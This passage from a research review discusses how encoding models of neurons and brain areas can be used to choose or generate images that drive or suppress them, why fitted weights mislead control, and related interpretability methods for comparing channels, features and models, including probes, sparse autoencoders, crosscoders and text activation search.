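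Prince and colleagues also made controversial stimuli, images for which one model predicted high firing and the other predicted suppression. Only the robust model's predictions correlated positively with the recordings. Wang (2025), in *Talk at VSS2025 Symposium Model-optimized stimuli*, reports that firing fell in response to images chosen to raise the standard model's prediction and lower the robust model's, and rose in response to images chosen to do the opposite. Wang interprets this to mean that the two models share the features that matter most for predicting responses to photographs, but that the features specific to the standard model are more often spurious.

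The experiment covered two networks and ten selected sites. Wang (2025) presented a larger comparison that November in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*. It used ten networks and five macaques, with recordings from V3, V4 or anterior IT. The networks included AlexNet, ResNets and vision transformers, some of them robust. All except AlexNet predicted responses to new photographs about equally well, but their accentuated images looked quite different. The robust ResNet and the robust transformer gave the most consistent control, with correlations above 0.8 at some sites.

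The group published a longer paper in 2026, which Reznik and colleagues cite as evidence that robust networks give stronger control. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) also reports that models that failed at control in the evaluation tended to add fine, high-frequency patterns. Some of these models could still predict which images made by other models would work.

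### How regression can hide a large error

Wang and colleagues explain these findings with a simplified linear model. It predicts a neuron's response from a weighted sum of an image's features, so a wrong weight causes little error if its feature hardly varies between photographs. To control the neuron, a program changes each feature in proportion to its weight, and the same wrong weight can then dominate the change.

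Suppose images have only two features. Across photographs, the first has a variance of 1, and the second, a fine pattern, has a variance of 0.01. The neuron responds only to the first, so its true weights are (1, 0), but the model's fitted weights are (1, 3). The error adds 3² × 0.01 = 0.09 to the variance of the predictions, raising it to 1.09. The squared correlation between predicted and true responses is 1/1.09, so the model explains about 92% of the variance.

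Suppose a program moves an image one unit along the fitted direction. The weight vector has length √(1² + 3²) = 3.16, so the first feature changes by 1/3.16 = 0.32 and the second by 3/3.16 = 0.95. The predicted response rises by 3.16, but the true response rises by only 0.32. The second feature has moved more than nine standard deviations, far beyond anything in the photographs.

The example also shows how a model that steers badly can still accurately predict the effects of images made with another model. If a better model makes an image by raising the first feature by 1, the faulty model correctly predicts a rise of 1, because its bad weight matters only when the second feature changes.

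Many small errors in the weights can have the same effect as a single weight of 3 in place of 0. In ordinary regression with uncorrelated features, the typical error in a weight is the standard deviation of the noise divided by the product of √n and the standard deviation of the feature, where n is the number of images. With 800 images and a noise level of 1, that is about 0.035 for the first feature and 0.35 for the second. A network layer can have thousands of features. If 100 of them vary as little as the second, the vector of their errors has a length of about √100 × 0.35 = 3.5.

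The experimenters reduced this problem by using ridge regression, which penalises large weights and shrinks those of low-variance features most. But a penalty strong enough to remove the errors could also remove the weights of features that the neuron depends on. Wang and colleagues use random matrix theory, which describes the typical behaviour of large tables of random numbers, to predict which weights will be least reliable. Their prediction depends on the number of images, the number of features and the noise in the neuron's responses.

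This explanation also fits the simulation by Gaziv and colleagues, in which control fell well short of the prediction even though the network matched its target perfectly.

The theory is linear, though, and real encoding models are nonlinear, so their sensitivity to a change in the image depends on the network as well as on the fitted weights. This may be why robust training helps, since it makes a network less sensitive to small pixel changes before anyone fits a readout to brain data.

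In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) measured how sensitive models of human face, body and scene areas are to small image changes. They used 14 standard networks and several robust versions of ResNet-50. The standard models predicted brain responses with similar accuracy, but changes too small for people to see could push their predictions far outside the normal range. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect. The robust models were much more stable.

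### Why subtracting similar components is riskier

Wang and colleagues consider one component at a time. Extending their reasoning to pairs suggests that decoupling two similar components is the riskiest use of a fitted model, because subtracting one axis from the other cancels what the components share but leaves any independent fitting errors. This is an inference from the theory, not an experimental result.

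Suppose the true axes of areas A and B each have length 1 and their correlation is 0.92. Their sum has length 1.96 and their difference has length 0.40. Each fitted axis also contains an error of length 0.3, unrelated to the other error and to the true axes. The errors combine to a length of √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.42, whether the program adds or subtracts the axes. The real share of the predicted effect is the squared true length divided by the sum of the squared true length and the squared error length.

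| Goal | True length | Error length | Real share of predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive A | 1.00 | 0.30 | 92% |
| Drive both | 1.96 | 0.42 | 96% |
| Drive A, suppress B | 0.40 | 0.42 | 47% |
| Drive A, suppress B, if their true axes are unrelated | 1.41 | 0.42 | 92% |

The models that work well for driving one or both areas would therefore lose about half their predicted effect when used to separate the two.

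The situation could be worse, because researchers see only the fitted axes. With errors of length 0.3, two areas with identical true axes would have fitted axes with a correlation of 1/1.09, or 0.92, and a program trying to separate them would be following only errors. Prince and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 for the PPA and RSC in one person.

One way to check whether the PPA's and RSC's axes reliably differ is to fit each area's model twice, on separate halves of the photographs. The difference is not reliable if two PPA fits resemble each other no more than a PPA fit resembles an RSC fit. Testing on another person also helps. In the 2024 trial, the second person's predicted PPA and RSC responses moved in the intended directions, so the difference was probably not all error, although both people's models used the same AlexNet features.

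Averaging over people can reduce the problem considerably. If eight people had the same true axes and independent errors, averaging their models would shrink the errors by a factor of √8 and raise the real share from 47% to 88%. Gifford and colleagues averaged predictions over people for relational neural control.

Errors that two models share cancel when a program subtracts one model's response from the other's, but add up when it looks for images that drive both areas. Starting each model from different random weights, as Gifford and colleagues did, therefore protects the search for alignment more than the search for decoupling.

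### Ways to reduce the risk

Choosing photographs from a library avoids the worst of the problem, because low-variance features vary little from one photograph to another. In the two-feature example, if the features are normally distributed, photographs with a predicted response of 3.16 have an average true response of 3.16/1.09, or about 2.9. The synthetic image with the same predicted rise produced a true rise of 0.32. But a library may not contain the images that best separate two areas, and when the areas are similar, the largest predicted gaps are still likely to be partly due to prediction error.

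Image generators also discourage unnatural changes. *BrainACTIV* uses a diffusion model to edit a reference photograph so that an area's predicted response rises or falls, much like accentuation with a generator added. The scanner experiment by Henderson and colleagues also used a diffusion model. Prince and colleagues avoided generators because they wanted to test the encoding model without assumptions from another network. A generator can make a weak encoding model more useful for control, but it also obscures how much of the final image came from the encoding model.

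Robust networks have the best record so far in the monkey experiments, but they are not a complete solution. Reznik and colleagues, whose robust classifiers often disagreed with people, point out that images made with a robust network can work on a brain even if the network and the brain correspond only in part.

Checking images with a second encoding model, as Chen and colleagues did, also helps. Suppose another model of the same two-feature neuron has weights (1, −2). The first model predicted that its chosen step would raise the response by 3.16, but the second predicts that the same step will lower it by 1.58, and this disagreement reveals the problem. Averaging the two models gives weights (1, 0.5). A unit step in that direction raises the true response by 0.89, compared with a predicted 1.12.

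McNeal and Ratan Murty's results suggest that this check would catch many bad images. Small changes designed for one standard model had little effect on other standard models, even though all of them predicted the brain about equally well. Changes designed for robust models transferred better. When the team allowed these changes to be larger, they became recognisable, and images made for the FFA looked either more or less face-like. However, transfer between two robust models is less convincing than transfer between very different models, because similar training may give the robust models the same errors.

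Even after all these checks, the brain's response is still only a prediction. An abstract published by the Vision Sciences Society in May 2026 describes Cortex, a comparison of 126 encoding models of the FFA, PPA and extrastriate body area across eight fMRI datasets. Models fitted to large collections of natural images generalised better than those fitted to smaller ones, but the models failed systematically on synthetic images and video. Even the best predictors often failed to reproduce findings from earlier experiments.

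Scanning new people can show whether a predicted separation is real, and it has confirmed one between two parts of a single brain area. In *Functionally distinct sub-regions of the parahippocampal place area*, Koushik, Abate and colleagues (2026) grouped the PPA's voxels by their responses in four people who had seen each of 185 images 20 times. They found that an anterior and a posterior cluster accounted for more than 95% of the variance. They then fitted a model to each cluster and used the models to find pairs of images that should drive one cluster and suppress the other.

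In a pre-registered experiment with 15 people, the anterior part responded more to sparse spatial layouts and the posterior part more to images rich in objects and texture. The many repeats in the original recordings may have helped by reducing noise in the fitted models. The same contrast did not reliably divide the other scene areas tested, including the RSC.

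## Applying the search to parts of artificial networks

A program can compute exactly how each part of an artificial network responds to an image, so researchers can confirm that the image separates two parts without using a scanner. There is no noise to average out and no encoding model to fit, which rules out the errors in fitted weights that weaken control of neurons. Researchers can also test as many images as their computers allow. The generative search that Gifford and colleagues ran on V1 and V4 used about 375,000 images per run. Showing that many to a monkey for 100 milliseconds each would take more than ten hours, even without pauses. In an artificial network, researchers can also use ablation, which means switching off one part to see how the network's answers change.

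A brain model may predict the wrong response to an unnatural image. An artificial network's response is exact, but it can still mislead because the image may activate the network quite differently from how photographs do, as Geirhos and colleagues found for ordinary visualisations. The counterexamples about shared and unique content also still apply, because they concern how to interpret a response, not how to measure it.

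### A procedure for two channels

A limited literature search in December 2026 found no study that ran all four conditions from the V1 and V4 search on two components of one artificial network. The following procedure is therefore a proposal, though researchers have tried most of its steps separately. It compares two channels, A and B, from the same layer of an image classifier.

1. Run a reference set of ordinary photographs, say 50,000, through the network. Average each channel's output over all positions, and rescale the results to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
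2. Rank the photographs for each of the four conditions, by the sum or the difference of the two responses. Count only photographs that move both channels at least half a standard deviation in the intended direction.
3. Search for synthetic images under the same rule, using at least two image generators and ten random starting points for each.
4. Compare the synthetic images with the best photographs, and note which features appear in both.
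5. Make new pictures that contain those features separately, together and not at all.
6. Switch off each channel, then both, and measure the effect on the network's answers.

Rescaling makes the two channels comparable. Suppose A's responses average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and B's average 3.0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. An image that gives A 2.0 and B 4.5 puts A three standard deviations above its average and B only one, even though B's raw response is larger. Ono and colleagues solved a similar problem by scaling the errors of all their encoding models against the same 100 photographs, none of which they had used for fitting, testing or making metamers.

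Many networks pass each channel's output through a ReLU, a function that turns negative values into zero. Reading the channel before this step helps the search, because afterwards a mildly suppressed channel and a strongly suppressed one can both read zero, leaving no gradient to follow. But the next layer receives zero in both cases, so suppressing the channel further doesn't affect the rest of the network.

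Ranking the photographs for more pairs takes little extra computing. A layer with 512 channels has 130,816 possible pairs, but a single pass through the photographs gives the responses needed to rank them for every pair. However, *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* points out that searching a large image collection takes a lot of computing and can still miss informative images, which is a reason to generate some as well.

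Finding an image that separates A and B means little by itself, as the worst-case metamers showed, but it means more if the same search separates few other pairs in the layer as widely.

### A worked pair

In this invented example, the photographs that activate channels A and B most are all of bicycles, and the channels' responses have a correlation of 0.7. The table gives the responses in standard deviations, with A's listed first.

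| Condition | Best photograph | Responses | Typical generated image | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive both | Bicycle | 3.1, 2.4 | Wheels with spokes | 4.8, 3.9 |
| Suppress both | Fog | −0.9, −0.8 | Almost plain grey | −1.0, −0.9 |
| Drive A, suppress B | Dinner plate | 1.9, −0.9 | Thick rings | 3.4, −2.2 |
| Drive B, suppress A | Folding fan | −0.7, 1.6 | Thin lines spreading from a point | −0.9, 3.8 |

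The photographs and the generated images both suggest that A responds to rings and B responds to spreading lines. A bicycle wheel has both. If only one of the generators had produced rings, the rings might have been due to that generator rather than the channel.

The experimenter then draws four simple pictures to test the explanation.

| Picture | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | −0.9 | −0.8 |
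| Ring | 2.6 | −1.9 |
| Spreading lines | −0.8 | 2.7 |
| Ring and spreading lines | 2.7 | 1.6 |

Adding the lines raises B by 3.5 and hardly changes A, so the lines affect only B. Adding the ring raises A by 3.5 but also lowers B by 1.1, so the ring is not unique to A. The search results alone don't reveal this difference. In the last condition, A counted as suppressed only because a picture without a ring leaves it below its average. Real channels are rarely this tidy, but a program can easily test thousands of pictures in which the features vary in size, position and colour.

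Finally, the experimenter switches off each channel by fixing it at its average response to the reference photographs. Fixing it at zero would disturb the network more, because zero is two standard deviations below B's average. The table shows how often the network then recognises three kinds of object.

| Switched off | Bicycles | Plates | Fans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90% | 80% | 78% |
| A | 84% | 62% | 77% |
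| B | 83% | 79% | 59% |
| Both | 58% | 61% | 58% |

The network relies on A to recognise plates and on B to recognise fans. For bicycles, switching off either channel lowers accuracy by 6 or 7 percentage points, but switching off both lowers it by 32, so each channel can partly make up for the loss of the other. If switching off A had changed nothing, the network might not use what A responds to, or a third channel might carry the same information. Switching off some unrelated channels is also a useful comparison, because accuracy may fall a little whichever channels the network loses.

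### What probes and similarity scores leave out

A researcher could also study these channels with a probe, a single-unit search or a similarity score. Each answers a different question.

| Method | Question | Chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Can a simple readout recover this property from the component? | The property |
| Single-unit activation maximisation | What drives this component most? | The component |
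| Similarity score | How alike are the two components' responses across these images? | The components and the images |
| Contrast search | Which images drive both components, and which drive only one? | The components and the source of images |

A probe's high accuracy doesn't prove that a component represents a property, because a flexible enough probe can learn the task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed measuring this with selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activity of ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept wherever it appeared, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising them word by word.

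| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real labels. But the one with 1,000 hidden units learned the random labels almost as well, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Accuracy was slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), while selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

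*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that such control tasks are too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, so pure memorisation is the best strategy.

Researchers have since adapted the idea to other problems. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying a language model's internal state from its written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting only the position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states from the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis did better than their controls.

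Control tasks don't protect against correlated features. In the earlier library of 100 photographs, area A responded only to texture and area B only to objects, but 80 of the photographs had either both features or neither. A probe that predicts an object whenever A responds would be right 80% of the time. On random labels it would be right about half the time, giving a selectivity of about 30 points, and A would appear to represent objects. A contrast search would expose the mistake by finding images that have texture but no object.

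The search finds photographs on which these two areas disagree. A similarity score, such as their correlation of 0.6, doesn't identify those photographs, but the search doesn't show how common they are, so it is useful to report the score and the photographs together.

### Images on which two classifiers disagree

The closest existing image searches compare whole networks. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, looked for images that one classifier confidently assigns to a class and another does not. Their program maximises

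p_f(y | x) − p_g(y | x)

where p_f and p_g are the probabilities that the two classifiers give to class y for image x. The images come from Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that makes pictures from text. The program follows the gradient back through every step of the diffusion process, and adjusts the starting noise and the numbers that represent the text prompt.

When Augustin and colleagues compared a robust network with a standard one, the images that only the robust network recognised kept the object's shape but had smooth, cartoon-like surfaces. This fits earlier evidence that robust networks rely more on shape.

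Another search compared a network trained on ImageNet with CLIP, which classifies an image by how well it matches the name of each class. The search produced images that CLIP mislabeled, including waffles as a "waffle iron", stone bridges as a "steel arch bridge", and an ordinary spoon on a wooden table as a "wooden spoon". Parts of the class names seem to cause these unexpected errors.

The team then found real photographs of the same kinds, and CLIP made the same mistakes on them. It also labelled 14% of the viaducts in ImageNet's validation set as steel arch bridges. Testing on photographs is a good way to deal with off-manifold images, because it shows whether an error found with generated images also happens outside the search.

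The same program gave a result closer to a comparison of components. Augustin and colleagues chose four neurons in the last layer before the output of a single classifier that all responded to some kind of water. They ran a separate search for each neuron and got a different type of water each time. Each image strongly activated its target neuron but not the other three, although the score did not penalize activating them.

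Searching for one unit at a time can therefore be enough when the units prefer clearly different images. It is less likely to work for units whose best images look alike, such as the two bicycle channels, and it doesn't look for images that drive several units together.

The team also altered real photographs to raise or lower a single neuron's response. For a neuron that contributed to the class "fiddler crab", raising the response added sand and lowering it removed sand, while the crab stayed much the same. The network's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed greatly with the sand. Such an edit tests a suspected feature more directly than a new image does, because most of the picture stays the same.

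### Comparing networks concept by concept

A program can look for concepts that one network represents and another lacks, instead of generating images. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, cut photographs of one class of object into patches and recorded a network's response to each patch. They described these responses as mixtures of ten "concepts", patterns of activity that recur across patches. They tried to predict the strength of each concept from a second network's responses. If the prediction is poor, the second network may lack the concept.

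The researchers first tested the method on a difference they had created. They trained one network on bird photographs in which a small pink square often appeared with the common eider. In the second network's training photographs, the square appeared equally often with every species, so it didn't help identify any of them. The first network developed a concept for the pink square that could not be predicted from the second network's responses (the correlation was about zero). Two other concepts that the researchers checked were highly similar in both networks.

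Two networks trained on ImageNet differed in a less obvious way. A ResNet-50 had a concept for hands lifting a barbell. Predictions of this concept from a vision transformer, a different type of network, were too high for pictures of weight plates and too low for pictures of people around gym equipment. The transformer seems to lack a specific feature for hands lifting weights.

The team looked at the patches with the largest prediction errors as well as those with the strongest responses. They point out that two networks can share their top images for a concept and still disagree about all the others.

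Kondapaneni and colleagues also tested whether the differences affect a network's decisions. In a gentler version of ablation, they replaced a concept's actual strengths in one network with those predicted from the other, then ran the rest of the first network. Poorer predictions changed the output more when the concept was important, but even poor predictions of unimportant concepts changed almost nothing.

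A follow-up method, described in *Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025), looks directly for groups of images that draw similar responses from one network but very different responses from the other. It takes each image in turn and ranks all the others, separately for each network, by how similar the network's responses to them are to its response to that image. An image that drops from 1st place in one network's ranking to 101st in the other's counts for much more than one that drops from 500th to 600th, because only the first change separates images that one network treats as very similar.

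One experiment applied the new method to two versions of a small network that had learned to recognise the handwritten digits 3, 5 and 8. The earlier version was 94% accurate and the final one 98%. A standard method of extracting concepts gave practically the same pictures for both. The new method found groups of digits that the earlier version treated as similar and the final version distinguished.

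This method is closely related to decoupling two areas by their response patterns, but its results are easier to interpret because the groups also show which images produce similar responses in each network. Both methods need only two sets of responses to the same images, so a researcher could use either to compare two layers of one network.

### Dictionaries shared between networks

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to compare. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to represent a layer's activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature in the dictionary can then serve as a component.

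Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (*Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025) trained a single dictionary of 6,144 features for three vision networks. At each training step, they encoded one network's activity as a short list of active features, then used that list to reconstruct the activity of all three. A feature therefore helps the reconstruction most when it has the same meaning in every network.

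More than 1,000 features were active about equally often in all three networks. Such a feature could still respond to different images in each network, so the team also measured how often all three responded to the same part of the same image. For roughly the 100 most important features, this happened 50% to 80% of the time that the feature was active. A few features, including some that respond to lines converging towards a vanishing point, were active almost only in one network, DinoV2.

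Thasarathan and colleagues then used the dictionary for what they call coordinated activation maximisation. For each network *i*, the program looks for

x⁽ⁱ⁾ = arg max [zₖ⁽ⁱ⁾(x) − λR(x)]

where zₖ⁽ⁱ⁾(x) is the activity of feature k when network i sees image x, and R(x) is a penalty that keeps the image natural-looking. Despite the name, this makes a separate image for each network, and nothing in the formula connects one image to another.

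The results compare images from separate single-unit searches. Simple features such as curves appeared at a larger scale in DinoV2's images than in the others. But each network might respond just as strongly to the images made for the others, which could be checked by testing every image on all three networks. Because each network has its own readout for every feature, a program could also search for one image that activates a given feature in DinoV2 but not in the other two.

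### Features that only seem unique

Researchers use a similar kind of dictionary, the crosscoder, mostly to compare two versions of a language model. It describes the activity of both versions with one list of active features, but each feature can contribute differently to each version. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared a base model with a version trained for chat. If b and c are the sizes of a feature's contributions to the base and chat models, the usual measure of uniqueness is

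Δ = ½ × [1 + (c − b) / max(b, c)]

A feature that contributes equally to both models scores 0.5, and one that contributes only to the chat model scores 1. Minder and colleagues counted features scoring between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared, and those scoring above 0.9 as "chat-only".

They found that most of the features that a standard crosscoder labelled chat-only were not specific to the chat model. The cause was a penalty in training that grows with b + c, which can mislead in two ways:

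- Suppose a feature is strong in the chat model and weak in the base model. Including the weak contribution improves the reconstruction only slightly but adds to the penalty, so training can shrink b to zero although the base model does have the feature.
- A shared feature with b = c = 1 incurs the same penalty as two separate features, one with b = 1 and c = 0 and the other with b = 0 and c = 1. Training may therefore split one shared feature into a "base-only" and a "chat-only" copy. The team found pairs of this kind that pointed in exactly the same direction.

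A different training method, BatchTopK, largely solved the problem. It limits how many features can be active and doesn't penalise the size of their contributions, so splitting a shared feature counts as two features towards the limit instead of one.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the chat-only features affected the model's behaviour. They added groups of these features to the base model's activity, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and compared the resulting predictions with the chat model's own. With BatchTopK, the half of the features with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap near the start of a response, and the other half closed 6%. With standard training, the half with the highest Δ did no better than the rest, so Δ was a meaningful measure only with BatchTopK.

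Two later studies, *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) and *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), use BatchTopK to avoid these artefacts. Training can also be biased in the opposite direction. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports that standard crosscoders tend to learn shared features at the expense of unique ones. One remedy it tests reserves 10% of the dictionary for features that must be identical in both models, which leaves more room for unique features in the rest.

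The boundary between shared and unique features is not always clear. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary language model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each input. The values of Δ did not fall into three separate groups. The researchers counted 18,940 shared features using a range of 0.3 to 0.7, and would have counted fewer with the narrower range that Minder and colleagues used.

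### Searching for text instead of images

Searching for text is harder than searching for images, because a program can make a pixel slightly brighter but has to replace whole words or word pieces, called tokens, and test the result. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, used gradients to suggest replacements and looked for text that was both fluent and effective at activating a chosen part of the model. *ContextBench* (2025) provides a standard set of tests for such methods.

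*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) builds up several short texts from single tokens, then improves them by replacing tokens. The replacements come partly from gradients and partly from the language model's own predictions. The method produced a higher activation than a common gradient-based method for 70.4% of 486 learned features of a small language model.

They also had three people, one of them an author, rate how clearly the texts showed what each feature responds to. For texts made with the gradient-based method, activation correlated with the ratings at 0.645. Nguyen and colleagues found no such link for images, so strong activation may be a better sign of a meaningful result in text than in images.

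Cardoso and colleagues also tried to activate two features with one text. They scored each text by

(f₁^0.1 + f₂^0.1)^10

where f₁ and f₂ are the activities of the two features. The small exponent strongly favours a balance. Activities of 20 and 0 give a score of 20, while 19 and 1 give about 5,000, and 10 and 10 give 10,240, although the total activity is always 20. In one of three published examples, the team combined a feature for Marvel films with one for magnets, and the resulting text contained the words "Stark magnet" (Tony Stark is a Marvel character). Some other pairs failed because the two features respond to different tokens and can't both be active at the same point in a text.

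This corresponds to the "drive both" condition. The literature search found no work that searches for text that raises one language-model feature while suppressing another. For most pairs the task would be trivial, because such a feature is inactive on most text and its activity can't fall below zero. For example, text that strongly activates the magnet feature will usually leave the Marvel feature at zero.

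The search would be more useful for features that are usually active together. Suppose a model has one feature for Marvel films and another for superheroes in general. Text about Batman, who belongs to a rival publisher, should activate only the superhero feature, and text about the Marvel studio's finances might activate only the Marvel feature. If the search finds no text that activates one feature without the other, the two may be near-duplicates, or the search may have missed such text.
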